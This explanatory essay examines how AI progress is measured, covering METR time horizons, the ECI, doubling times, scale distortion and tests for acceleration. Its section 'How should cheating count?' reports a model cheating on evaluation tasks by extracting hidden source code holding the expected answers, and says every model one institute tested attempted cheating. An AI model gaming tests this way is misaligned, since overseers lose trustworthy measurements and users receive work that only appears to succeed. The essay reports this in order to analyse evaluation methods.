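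The ratio between the 50% and 80% time horizons varies by model because it depends on the slope. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that Opus 4.5 had a record 50% horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes, but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, about the same as older models. Someone who needed reliable results might have noticed no improvement.

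### The trend and its doubling time

GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, could complete tasks that take a programmer about 30 seconds. According to Lee, GPT-4 raised this to 4 minutes in March 2023, o1 to 40 minutes in December 2024 and GPT-5 to 3 hours in August 2025. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026.

In January 2026, METR replaced its original set of 170 tasks with a set of 228 and published doubling times for both.

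| Models released | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, January 2026 tasks | Yearly growth, January 2026 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

The first row is nearly the same for both sets partly because METR didn't retest the oldest models, so it used their original estimates in both trends.

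Growth in task length looks faster the later the measurement period starts. This is consistent with acceleration, but the shorter periods also contain fewer models, so a statistical test is needed to tell whether the trend changed. *METR Time Horizons* estimates recent growth at about tenfold a year and predicts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and error, with rewards for success) takes up a sizable share of companies' spending on compute.

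### How much the trend depends on the tasks

The post-2023 doubling time for the time horizon fell from 165 to 131 days without any new models, because the new tasks lowered the estimates for old models and raised those for recent ones. The estimate for an early version of GPT-4 fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, while GPT-5's rose from 138 minutes to 214. These models were released 29 months apart, so the time horizon doubled about every 6.2 months between them on the original tasks and about every 4.9 months on the new ones.

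METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty, since it had no rigid rule for choosing them. A change of a month or so in the doubling time may therefore come from the choice of tasks. METR still considers the new set better overall, which is plausible because it removed or rewrote tasks that were confusing, easy to cheat on or wrongly scored. The estimates also depend on how METR fits the data. In March 2026, it corrected its modelling, which lowered its estimates for recent AI models by up to 20%.

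The estimates are least certain for the best models. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.5 on the new tasks runs from 2.8 to 12 hours, and Lee gives an interval of 5 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. To locate the 50% point, METR needs tasks that a model usually fails as well as tasks that it usually solves, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set. The estimate of 12 hours for Opus 4.6 was twice that for GPT-5.2, which had come out only two months earlier, but at the bottom of the interval Opus 4.6 would be no better than GPT-5.2. METR's David Rein described the measurement as "extremely noisy."

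The human times are uncertain too. The January set has 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, and METR has timed people on only 5 of them and estimated the rest. If people needed only half the estimated time for the long tasks, Opus 4.5's time horizon would be 160 minutes instead of 320. GPT-4's would stay at 3.5 minutes because it depends on short tasks. The doubling time between the two models would rise from 4.9 months to 5.8.

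In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that the people METR did time were a very small and biased sample, drawn from its staff's peers. This is a good reason to distrust the time horizons themselves, but a weaker reason to distrust their trend. If everyone METR timed took twice as long as a typical professional, every time horizon would be double what it should be, but the doubling time would still be correct. Errors change the trend only if they are proportionally larger or smaller for long tasks than for short ones. The estimated times for long tasks are therefore a bigger problem for measuring the rate of progress.

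The testing software had less effect on the results. METR switched to different software in January and ran five models on the original tasks with both programs. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon rose from 122 minutes to 164, and o3's fell from 94 to 78. These differences are small compared with the confidence intervals, and the two programs gave almost the same results on the new tasks.

### How should cheating count?

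In June 2026, METR published three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol because the model had cheated on some tasks, for example by extracting hidden source code that described the expected answer. Notes from the Circus' *The Automated Understudy* quotes the results: 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, about 71 hours if METR left out attempts with cheating, and over 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR didn't consider any of these a robust measurement.

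A fairly small amount of cheating can have a large effect on a model's estimated time horizon. For example, a model might attempt 20 tasks that take people 16 hours each, solving ten honestly, failing four and cheating on six. Its success rate is 50% if the six count as failures, 71% if they are excluded and 80% if they count as successes. With a logistic slope of 0.6 per doubling of task length, the corresponding time horizons are 16, 46 and 79 hours.

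None of the three rules is clearly right. Counting cheating as failure understates the ability of a model that could have solved the task without cheating. Leaving out those attempts assumes that the model would have done as well on them as on the others, although it may cheat mostly on tasks it can't otherwise solve. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Counting it as failure at least measures what a user would get, since a program that passes the tests but doesn't work is useless to them.

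The choice of rule matters even more for the rate of progress than for any single comparison of levels. About ten and a half months passed between GPT-5's release and METR's evaluation of Sol. Starting from GPT-5's 214 minutes, the time horizon doubled every 6.3 months under the first rule, every 2.4 months under the second and every 1.7 months under the third. The problem extends beyond Sol. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that every model it had tested for cheating had attempted it.

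### Longer tasks and tasks that need judgment

METR published its next major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, on 20 November 2026. In it, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) evaluated public models on abilities that matter for automating AI research. In the rest of the title, they write that these abilities "are getting harder to measure".

Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review, explains that METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. The longer tasks help with the problem that Opus 4.6 exposed, because the best models can now fail often enough for METR to locate the 50% point. But METR estimated how long the new tasks would take people, so the scale is still least reliable for the longest tasks.

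The exponential trend continued on tasks with checkable answers. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the time horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. That is about 110 days, which falls between METR's January figures for models since 2023 and models since 2024. This supports the faster trend of recent years but doesn't show a further speed-up. It also doesn't show the slowdown that *METR Time Horizons* predicted, although a slowdown would take a while to appear in a trend fitted over several years.

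A rough check gives a similar answer. Going from Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February to a 40-hour week for Astra in September takes 1.7 doublings in seven months, or one every four months. But this estimate is very uncertain. If Opus 4.6's true time horizon was 5 hours, the doubling time was 2.3 months, and if it was 66 hours, there was no growth.

Both news reports say METR's original chart found a doubling time of about four months, but the original figure was seven. A doubling time of 3.6 months would be hardly any change from four months, but compared with seven it suggests that growth has nearly doubled in speed.

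Models did much worse on tasks that need judgment. METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI systems and had its researchers score the designs. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that none of the designs were useful, unless a design can clear the bar without being useful. Faisal reports instead that no model cleared the bar on work that needs judgment. Either way, nobody can calculate a doubling time from a few verbal grades, without knowing how many grades there are between "borderline" and "excellent" or whether the steps are equal. Matt Putz, who worked on the update, expects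 that trends on hard-to-verify tasks will remain difficult to establish.

Companies can use reinforcement learning most easily where a computer can check the answer, as in programming and mathematics. The tasks in METR's original set are also like this, because METR wanted to score them automatically. So the time horizon measures models on the kind of work their training suits best. Choosing a research direction is harder to check, since it may take months to find out whether the choice was good, and people may disagree even then. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the more creative evaluations and wasn't surprised that models fell short on them.

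### How well does AI do on real work?

METR's original tasks lack more than judgment. Few of them penalise mistakes or require a model to use a limited resource efficiently, and none involve working with other people or AI systems. Witkin takes these points from METR's own paper, which also found that models did worse on "messier" tasks. A better test of what the time horizon means is how well AI does the work that companies actually give it.

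OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) complete research work inside the company.

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

By October, agents were still failing at more than half of the tasks that take a person two to four hours, while METR's tasks suggested a 50% horizon of about a week. Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models.

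In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Ramez Naam uses such figures to argue that the time horizon greatly overstates what AI can do in practice. He estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about 9 minutes at Google, which published a similar chart for a single period when it released Gemini 4 Argon. Estimates based on the ECI and METR's tasks are about nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, which are 33 and 41 times as long.

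Naam also argues that the gap is growing. He calculates that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict. This matters more than the gap's current size, because if the gap stayed at a factor of 33, the horizon on real work would be five doublings behind the horizon on METR's tasks, which is only a year and a half at 3.6 months per doubling. If the gap keeps growing, real work may take far longer to catch up.

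### An expert's hour and a newcomer's hour

The gap exists partly because METR and the companies measure human time differently. METR's times are for people who are generally skilled but new to the project. An engineer who wrote a piece of code might fix it in 20 minutes, while an equally good programmer new to it might take three hours. Naam acknowledges this and estimates the difference at up to tenfold.

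With the full tenfold difference, OpenAI's 16 minutes would become 160, and the gap would shrink from a factor of 33 to 3.3, or from about eighteen months of progress to six. With a threefold difference, the gap would still be a factor of 11, or about a year. So differences in who was timed could explain most of the size of the gap, but they can't explain why it would grow, unless the difference between experts and newcomers is larger for longer tasks.

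The 80% standard accounts for some of the rest. Real assignments are sometimes ambiguous or impossible, and an agent's tools sometimes break. If 15% of assignments are unsolvable for such reasons, an agent has to solve 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. On an S-curve with a slope of 0.6, the unsolvable assignments make its 80% horizon five times shorter but its 50% horizon only 1.5 times shorter. If more than 20% of assignments are unsolvable, the agent has no 80% horizon, however capable it is. Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for this, so his estimate depends on how many failures he attributed to the agents themselves.

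### Is real performance growing more slowly?

OpenAI's figures allow a rough check of Naam's claim about growth. If typical tasks in the two groups take 2.8 and 5.7 hours, an S-curve through each month's results gives these time horizons:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 2.6-fold |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3-fold |

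METR's doubling time of 3.6 months would give 3.8-fold growth over the same seven months. At the 50% standard, the length of tasks OpenAI's agents could complete doubled about every five months, somewhat slower than METR's trend. At the 80% standard it hardly grew, as Naam argues. The 80% figures are much less reliable, because they come from extending the curve to tasks about a tenth as long as the shortest in the data. October's figure matches Naam's 16 minutes partly by luck, since he used a different method.

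The two standards diverge because the curve became flatter, so task length predicted success less well in October than in March. The large differences between kinds of work suggest a reason. If agents become very good at monitoring training runs but stay poor at writing code for finished models, their failures depend more on the type of task and less on its length. They can then complete many long tasks but still fail some short ones, so the 50% horizon rises quickly while the 80% horizon barely moves, and a single time horizon summarizes their abilities poorly.

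Changes in the assignments could also hide progress, because researchers trust agents with harder work as the agents improve. Suppose that in March, 80% of three-hour assignments are routine, and agents complete 40% of the routine ones and 5% of the hard ones. Their overall success rate is 33%. By October, they complete 70% of the routine ones and 30% of the hard ones, but only 30% of assignments are routine. The overall rate is then 42%, a rise of only 9 percentage points, even though agents have improved by at least 25 points on each kind of work.

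Researchers may also keep the work they expect agents to fail at, in which case the success rate overstates what agents could do across the whole job. OpenAI could separate the effects of this selection from real improvement by saving a sample of March's assignments and giving them to each new agent.

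## Is acceleration real or a product of the chosen scale?

METR's time horizon has grown exponentially, while the ECI has risen roughly linearly, although both measure many of the same models. Progress therefore appears to speed up dramatically when the time horizon is plotted in hours on a linear axis, but looks fairly steady on the ECI. To tell whether progress is really accelerating, we'd need to know whether equal steps on either scale represent equal gains in capability.

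### Ordinal and interval scales

An ordinal scale gives only an order. Finishing positions in a race are ordinal, because second place beats third whether the gap was a minute or an hour. On an interval scale, equal steps mean equal amounts. Celsius is an interval scale, since going from 10° to 20° is the same rise as from 20° to 30°. But it has no true zero, so 20° isn't twice as hot as 10°. Hours have a true zero, so ratios of hours are meaningful too.

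An ordinal scale is enough to rank models. Acceleration compares the sizes of two gains, so it needs an interval scale.

Suppose the best model scores 10, 20 and 30 in three successive years. If only the order of the scores means anything, we can equally well square every score or take its square root, because the models stay in the same order.

| | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
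| Original | 10 | 20 | 30 | 10, then 10 |
| Squared | 100 | 400 | 900 | 300, then 500 |
| Square root | 3.2 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 1.3, then 1.0 |

Scores rise in every row, but progress is steady in the original, speeds up after squaring and slows down after taking square roots.

Calculus gives the general rule. Let C be capability on some scale, and let g be any smooth, increasing relabelling of it. By the chain rule:

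rate of g(C) = g′(C) × rate of C

Because g is increasing, g′ is positive and the rate keeps its sign. Differentiating again gives:

acceleration of g(C) = g″(C) × (rate of C)² + g′(C) × acceleration of C

The g″ term comes from the bend in the new scale. If C rises at a constant rate, only this term remains, so steady progress appears as acceleration on a scale that bends upward and as a slowdown on one that bends downward. The term grows with the square of the rate, so doubling the rate quadruples it. A straight-line conversion, such as Celsius to Fahrenheit, has no bend and keeps the sign of the acceleration.

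### One steady trend on four scales

Suppose an index rises by exactly 15 points a year and the time horizon doubles with every 5 points, roughly the ratio Epoch AI found when it launched the ECI. The last column shows a benchmark whose scores follow an S-curve with a difficulty of 130 and a slope of 0.1 per point.

| Year | Index | Time horizon | Base-2 logarithm of the horizon in minutes | Benchmark score |
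|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 minute | 0 | 5% |
| 1 | 115 | 8 minutes | 3 | 18% |
| 2 | 130 | 64 minutes | 6 | 50% |
| 3 | 145 | 8.5 hours | 9 | 82% |
| 4 | 160 | 68 hours | 12 | 95% |

The index rises by a steady 15 points a year, so it doesn't accelerate. The horizon doubles three times over those 15 points, so it grows eightfold a year, and its yearly gains rise from 7 minutes to 60 hours. The logarithm of the horizon grows at a constant rate. The score gains 13 percentage points in the first year, 32 in each of the next two and 13 in the fourth. It speeds up and then slows down because, in the formula, g″ for the score is positive below 50% and negative above it.

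All four columns describe the same models, and we can't determine by arithmetic which one is linear in capability. If we say that a doubling quantity is accelerating only when its doubling time shrinks, we have chosen the logarithmic scale.

### The argument about single benchmarks

In the worked case, we can convert between the scales because we know how each one bends. We usually don't know this for a real benchmark. Its designers choose the tasks and how much each one counts. Including many tasks of similar difficulty stretches the scale there, because a model that improves slightly can solve them all, while including few compresses it. The shape of a chart of scores therefore depends on the designers' choices as well as on the models, and we can't undo the distortion without knowing how each task relates to the ability we care about.

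Suppose 60 of a benchmark's 300 problems depend on one technique. A model that learns it gains 20 percentage points at once. On a chart, this looks the same as a broad improvement in mathematics, and telling the two apart requires checking which problems the model solved.

Combining many benchmarks helps if their distortions differ. But designers all tend to build tests that separate the best current models, so twenty benchmarks may provide far fewer than twenty independent pieces of evidence.

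### The argument about every current measure

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, extends the criticism to indices and time horizons. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Claims that AI is speeding up or slowing down need an interval scale of capability.
2. A measurement has to connect to capability in two steps, from the score to the skill tested and from that skill to what people care about.
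3. An ordering can survive loose connections, but equal intervals survive only if both connections are almost exact.
4. No current AI measure has connections that exact.

Sport illustrates the third premise. We can say that someone who runs 100 metres in 20 seconds is about half as fast as a professional sprinter, because the time almost directly measures what we mean by speed. Running speed also helps a footballer, but running 10% faster doesn't make a player 10% better at football.

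For the fourth premise, Lewis compares the ECI with IQ. Traditional IQ tests rank people and fit the ranks to a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. The step from 85 to 100 equals the step from 130 to 145 because the designers defined it that way. The ECI's intervals also come from an assumed curve. If a benchmark has a slope of 1, a rise in score from 27% to 50% counts as one unit of ability, and so does a rise from 88% to 95%.

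The exact choice of curve probably matters little for the broad trend, since Ho and colleagues got almost the same fit with a straight line. Lewis is more concerned about the assumption that every benchmark has a curve of the same shape, apart from its difficulty and slope. Without that assumption, the index would only rank models, because we could cube every model's ability and redraw every curve to cancel the cubing without changing the predicted scores.

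Epoch AI, by contrast, holds that a change in the index's slope indicates faster or slower progress, though it accepts that the absolute slope is meaningless. Lewis is right that this rests on an assumption, but showing that a scale could be distorted doesn't show that it is. For steady progress to look like a long acceleration, the curves would have to differ systematically from easy benchmarks to hard ones, because random differences in shape would partly cancel out.

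Measuring temperature once posed a similar problem. Mercury and alcohol expand slightly differently, so thermometers made with them give different readings. Physicists needed a theory of heat to settle on a scale, and there is no such theory yet for AI.

### Could two measures share one artefact?

The ECI and the time horizon both began to rise faster in 2024. *METR Time Horizons* treats the two trends as supporting each other and uses the ECI as a "sanity check" on the faster growth in METR's data. Lewis suggests that a change in the tests could explain both.

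Many benchmarks released since 2024 test mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, the skills that reasoning models are best at. If these benchmarks dominate the upper part of the ECI, the index measures a different mix of skills there than it does lower down. Lewis calculates that the slopes of benchmarks released from 2024 onward are, on average, about 1.5 times those of older ones, and he takes this as a sign of such a shift.

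METR's original tasks also combine different sets. About the easiest quarter are mostly single software actions, and most of the rest are longer tasks from another set. A long task resembles a chain of short ones. If a model's success rate per step rises from 90% to 95%, its success rate on a ten-step task rises from 35% to 60%. Steady improvement could therefore look like acceleration once models move on to the longer tasks, and growth in METR's data does speed up at about that point.

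A change to Claude Opus 4.6's results supports this explanation. If we count all the short tasks it failed as passes, its 50% time horizon falls by about a quarter, because the fitted curve becomes steeper and reaches 50% at a shorter task length. A model shouldn't look less capable for making fewer mistakes, so a single curve seems to fit the two kinds of task badly.

The case that acceleration is an artefact is weaker for the ECI. Steeper slopes don't inflate the index by themselves, because the fit estimates each benchmark's slope and allows for it. Lewis acknowledges that the same pattern would appear if benchmarks had become better at separating models and the index had corrected for this properly. Older benchmarks may also have gentle slopes because most models in the data score near those benchmarks' ceilings. If difficult work does depend more on reasoning, an index that gives reasoning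 more weight at the top of the scale may be measuring the right thing.

### Units with a meaning outside AI

Some critics of benchmark scores prefer natural units such as hours. If the time horizon grows eightfold in a year, models can complete tasks eight times as long, whatever unit of time is used and without an arbitrary zero. But the length of a task depends on which people testers timed, and equal increases in hours need not be equal increases in capability.

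Treating time horizons as a linear measure of progress leads to the strange conclusion that one version update was a bigger advance than all earlier AI research. Lewis cites horizons of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 for Opus 4.6. The 426-minute increase is larger than the whole distance from zero to Opus 4.5. The estimate for Opus 4.6 is very uncertain, but any exponential trend has this property. If horizons double every six months, the latest seven months always add more than all the time before them.

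Lewis suggests that the exponential growth in AI time horizons may reflect how long tasks take people more than how fast AI is improving. If the time a person needs grows exponentially with task difficulty, then steady progress to harder tasks produces exponential growth in the time horizon. Studies of human test-taking give this some support, since completion times are spread roughly symmetrically around their average on a logarithmic scale. When a commenter pointed out that the logarithm of the time horizon follows a straight line, Lewis answered that this doesn't settle whether capability is proportional to the horizon or to its logarithm.

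Lewis considers economic measures the least bad option because people care about them directly and can easily see why, for example, a doubling of unemployment matters. But the price customers will pay for an upgrade measures how much they value it, not how large the improvement is, and revenue also depends on competition and on how fast businesses adopt new tools. Measuring a trend in real units such as dollars also doesn't make it safe to extrapolate. One reader of Lewis's essay pointed out that if Anthropic's revenue kept growing at its recent rate, it would equal the rest of the world's output in about three years.

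Effective compute also gives meaningful ratios. If a new training method needs a tenth as much computing power as an old one for the same result, it is ten times as efficient. But ten times the effective compute doesn't make a model ten times as capable. Effective compute can support claims about acceleration in research efficiency, though we don't know how it converts to ability.

### Comparing rates within one scale

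The AECI's zero and unit don't affect METR's ratio of 1.9 for Anthropic, but a bend in the scale can. The measured ratio is:

measured ratio = true ratio × (average stretch in the later range / average stretch in the earlier range)

If the true rate of progress was constant, the same amount of progress would have to add 1.9 times as many points in the later range of the AECI as in the earlier one. Infobae reports a less precise overall estimate from METR, which put the current pace at close to double that of March 2024 to October 2025 but thought the real figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. At 1.3 times, a much smaller distortion in the scale would be enough to explain the apparent acceleration.

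Errors of that size do occur. Revisions to the ECI, for example, roughly halved the gap between o3 and GPT-5. But that gap was only a few points wide, and a similar error across a whole year of models is less likely.

A curved conversion between scales has less effect on measured acceleration over a narrow range of ability, because any smooth curve is almost straight over a short enough distance. At a sharp break in the trend, the models just before and just after have almost the same ability, so the slope of the conversion, g′, cancels and the ratio of rates is the same on every smooth scale. But measuring the rates requires several models on each side. At 15 points a year, one year on each side already covers 30 points, and a shorter period makes the estimates noisier.

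Researchers can avoid distortion from the chosen scale by comparing how long different developers take to cover the same range of capability. The time a company needs to go from GPT-4's level to GPT-5's depends only on the order of the models, so rescaling the scores doesn't change it if the order stays the same. A distorted scale therefore can't explain differences between developers, but a shorter time doesn't show that the frontier itself has accelerated, because a company that follows others can copy their methods.

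### Looking for the same break on different scales

If several measures speed up at the same date, a distortion in one measure's scale can't fully explain the acceleration. Epoch AI found acceleration on three measures: the ECI, the logarithm of the time horizon, and an index of mathematics benchmarks. However, some of the mathematics benchmarks also count towards the ECI, and all three measures rely heavily on tasks that suit reasoning models, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three unrelated measures would be.

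A better test would compare developers whose models score at different levels. If the scale exaggerates gains above a certain score, each developer will appear to speed up when its models reach that score, so the leader will appear to speed up first. If a new method speeds up the whole industry, all developers should speed up at about the same date, whatever their scores. In practice, the two patterns may be hard to tell apart because weaker developers sometimes adopt new methods late.

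Epoch AI could also refit its index using only benchmarks released before 2024. If the acceleration remained, the newer benchmarks couldn't have caused it. If it disappeared, we'd learn less, because the data are already sparse and removing more of them could hide a real change. Lewis didn't run this kind of test for that reason.

### Tracking milestones

Milestones can be dated without choosing a scale. For example, a model either completes all 32 steps of a simulated attack on a network or it doesn't, so the date of the first success doesn't depend on how capability is scored. Lewis recommends this kind of specific evidence. To judge whether AI is a major cybersecurity risk, he would look at incidents, insurance premiums, reported vulnerabilities and tests of hacking ability.

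A list of milestones doesn't give a rate of progress. If models reach one milestone after 12 months and the next after 6, progress may have doubled in speed, or the second step may have been half as large. Counting milestones per year assumes they are equally far apart, so the rate still depends on a choice of scale. Choosing the list in advance stops researchers from picking milestones to support a particular conclusion, but it doesn't make the steps equal.

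For forecasting, whether a scale has equal steps matters less than whether the trend on it continues. In the worked case, the index reaches 145 on the same day that the horizon reaches 8.5 hours and the score reaches 82%. If a dangerous ability appears at that point, the date is the same on every scale, but forecasts of that date depend on the scale used. In Year 2, extending a straight line through the last two horizons in minutes would predict a horizon of two hours for Year 3, while extending a line through their logarithms would correctly predict 8.5 hours.

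Forecasters should therefore use the scale whose trend has best predicted new models, even if its units have no deeper meaning. If the index then starts to rise faster, forecasts based on its old slope will give dates that are too late for any ability that appears at a fixed index value. But if the speedup comes only from a stretched scale, dangerous abilities will appear at higher index values than forecasters expected, and the old dates may still be right.

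## Has AI progress accelerated since 2023?

AI progress has accelerated since 2023 on most measures that cover the whole period. The best models' scores began to rise roughly twice as fast in 2024, around the time developers started training models to reason at length. It is much less clear whether their progress sped up again in 2026. Both judgments depend on sound scales, because an uneven scale can make steady progress look like a change in rate.

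### How to find a break in a trend

A break is a date at which the slope of a trend changes. To look for one, researchers fit a single line to the frontier models' scores, then fit two lines that meet at the breakpoint that leaves the smallest error. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, because they can have the same slope, so a better fit alone doesn't show that the trend changed.

One solution is to penalise the extra parameters. A single line has two parameters, a starting level and a slope. Two joined lines have four: a starting level, two slopes and the date of the break. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) weighs the error against the number of parameters:

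BIC = n × ln(squared error / n) + k × ln(n)

Here n is the number of models, k is the number of parameters, and a lower result is better. Two joined lines score better than a single line only if the single line's squared error is more than n^(2/n) times as large as theirs. The second line therefore has to reduce the squared error by just over a third with 12 models, and by a little under a quarter with 24.

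Another solution is to fit each curve to only the older models and check how well it predicts the newer ones. A curve that has bent to follow random errors will usually predict badly.

Both methods are better at showing that a break happened than at dating it. Suppose the rate rises from 8 to 15 points a year. If researchers place the break three months too early, the fitted line is wrong by at most 1.75 points, far less than the uncertainty in the scores of many older models.

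### The break in 2024

Ho and colleagues found slopes before and after April 2024 that convert to about 8 and 16 ECI points a year. Epoch AI later found a 90% acceleration at the same date on the ECI itself, from about 8 points a year to about 15. By December 2025, the frontier was roughly 12 points higher than it would have been at the old rate.

Growth in METR's time horizons also accelerated, but by an uncertain amount. Epoch AI estimates a 40% acceleration starting in October 2024. Ho and colleagues cite METR's original finding that the doubling time may have fallen from seven months to four, which would be a 75% acceleration.

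The rate before the break is the least certain part of the comparison because few models set records then. In Epoch AI's December 2025 table, the best score rose by about 7 points in the year before GPT-4's release, then hardly at all in the year after it. A trend starting at GPT-4 would therefore show almost no progress at first, followed by an enormous acceleration. The near-doubling is more believable, but it still compares recent progress with a period that included an unusual lull.

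### How soon could anyone notice?

Ho and colleagues used simulations to estimate how quickly researchers could detect a doubling in the rate of AI progress. They simulated models whose ability rose steadily until a chosen date and twice as fast afterwards, and benchmarks that grew harder at a constant rate. They then estimated the models' abilities from the benchmark scores alone and fitted two lines to the frontier. They counted the acceleration as detected if the ratio of the later slope to the earlier one exceeded a set threshold.

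With moderate noise in the scores, detecting the acceleration took two to three months. Raising the noise from half to four times the baseline level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when every model accelerated than when only a quarter of them did. A fourfold acceleration took only slightly less time to detect than a twofold one.

The method also raises many false alarms. In simulations with no acceleration, Ho and colleagues found that it still detected acceleration 38% of the time on average, with rates from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the observation period. Suppose the pace of progress doubles in 20 out of 100 such periods and the method detects 18 of them. It would also raise about 30 false alarms in the other 80, so most alarms would be wrong. Ho and colleagues recommend using the method alongside other evidence to decide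 what to investigate further.

On the real data, the ratio was 1.95, just short of the twofold threshold they were considering. Under that rule they would not have declared an acceleration, which is a good argument against relying on a single cut-off. They also checked how well the trend up to the start of September 2024 would have predicted the following year, and found that the forecast would have been slightly too low.

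### Eight curves on four measures

Epoch AI tested for acceleration more thoroughly in April 2026. It used four measures:

- the ECI, extended back to March 2022 with a score for GPT-3.5
- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon
- a mathematics index, which joins question-by-question results from several benchmarks with the same S-curve method as the ECI
- an index based on WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models write machine-learning code for unusual tasks

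Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure.

| Curve | Score after t years | What happens to the rate |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | a + bt | Stays constant |
| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning models and other models | Differs between the two groups, with a possible jump in level |
| Broken line | One line, or two that meet, whichever has the lower BIC | Changes once at most |
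| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) | Rises, but more and more slowly |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Rises by the same amount every year |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p | Rises at a pace that depends on p |
| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | Grows by the same percentage every year |
| Hyperbola | a + b / (t₀ − t) | Becomes infinite at time t₀ |

Epoch AI compared the curves using expanding-window validation, which imitates forecasting. For the ECI, it first fitted each curve to models released up to June 2024 and measured the curve's errors on later models. It then added the next model, fitted the curves again, and repeated this until it ran out of models. The main test was the typical error on models released within six months after each cut-off. Epoch AI chose the six-month window beforehand, as a compromise between forecasting far enough ahead and having enough data.

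Epoch AI also checked how easily the winning curve could change. It compared the curves again after leaving out one model at a time, or a tenth of the data when it used daily values. If another curve beat the original winner in at least 5% of these trials, Epoch AI counted that curve among the best too. This is a rough check rather than a formal significance test.

The reasoning split, which fits a separate line to reasoning models, predicted best on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. But it benefits from hindsight, because no company had released a reasoning model by June 2024 and nobody would have fitted a separate line for them then.

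Several other accelerating curves also did well on each of the three measures, so the study can't establish a law of growth. For example, the straight line 136 + 14t and the quadratic 136.5 + 11t + 1.5t², with t in years, never differ by more than one point over the first two years. That is too little to detect when the leading models' scores are uncertain by several points. After four years the curves differ by 12.5 points, and the line is rising by 14 points a year while the quadratic is rising by 23. Anyone extrapolating years ahead therefore needs a reason other than fit to choose between such curves.

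WeirdML scores showed no acceleration, and a single line predicted them best. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't focused on training for these conditions. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a real change in the trend. The result is weak evidence that progress on WeirdML didn't accelerate, though it is still a reason to doubt that all abilities sped up.

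### Why did progress speed up?

A reasoning model writes out a long series of intermediate steps before it answers. Developers train it mainly by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check, which makes the kinds of steps that led to correct answers more likely. Generating these steps makes each answer take much more inference compute, the computing power used to run a trained model. OpenAI released the first two reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024.

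Epoch AI's split between reasoning and non-reasoning models describes a jump in capability followed by faster progress, but it doesn't identify the cause. Developers increased reinforcement learning, inference compute and written reasoning over the same few months, so the trend alone doesn't show how much each contributed.

Inference compute can probably explain much of the jump. If we extend the trends in Epoch AI's September 2026 table to September 2024, reasoning models start about 5 points above non-reasoning models. Turning on extended reasoning made nearly as large a difference for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored 4.4 points higher with it in an early edition of the index. But a one-time switch to longer reasoning can't keep the rate high. Since September 2024, reasoning models have gained 14 points a year and non-reasoning models 6. To make up that difference with inference compute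 alone, developers would need almost two more gains the size of Sonnet 4.5's every year.

Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks is a better explanation for the steeper slope, because developers can keep adding tasks and training time. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) describes rapid gains during 2025 on questions with easily verified answers, largely without larger training runs. The best score on FrontierMath rose from about 10% to 25%. On Humanity's Last Exam, which covers more than 100 fields, it rose from about 5% to 25%, so the gains weren't confined to mathematics and programming. These results don't show that AI also improved faster at work whose quality is hard to check. The faster rate may also fade as reinforcement learning takes up more of developers' budgets.

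Targeted training may have inflated scores on popular kinds of task as well, which would fit the WeirdML result. The available evidence suggests a modest effect. Ho and colleagues found a gap between benchmarks with and without developers' published scores, but it wasn't statistically significant. The gap is equivalent to about 3 ECI points, or a quarter of the 12 extra points by December 2025. However, their comparison can't detect training that raises scores on both groups of benchmarks.

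More frequent releases are the least convincing explanation, because Epoch AI's results held up on daily values. If companies also release models sooner after training them, the public frontier moves closer to the best internal models. Cutting the delay from six months to three would bring forward three months of progress once, which could produce a jump but not a lasting increase in the rate.

### A break before the first reasoning model

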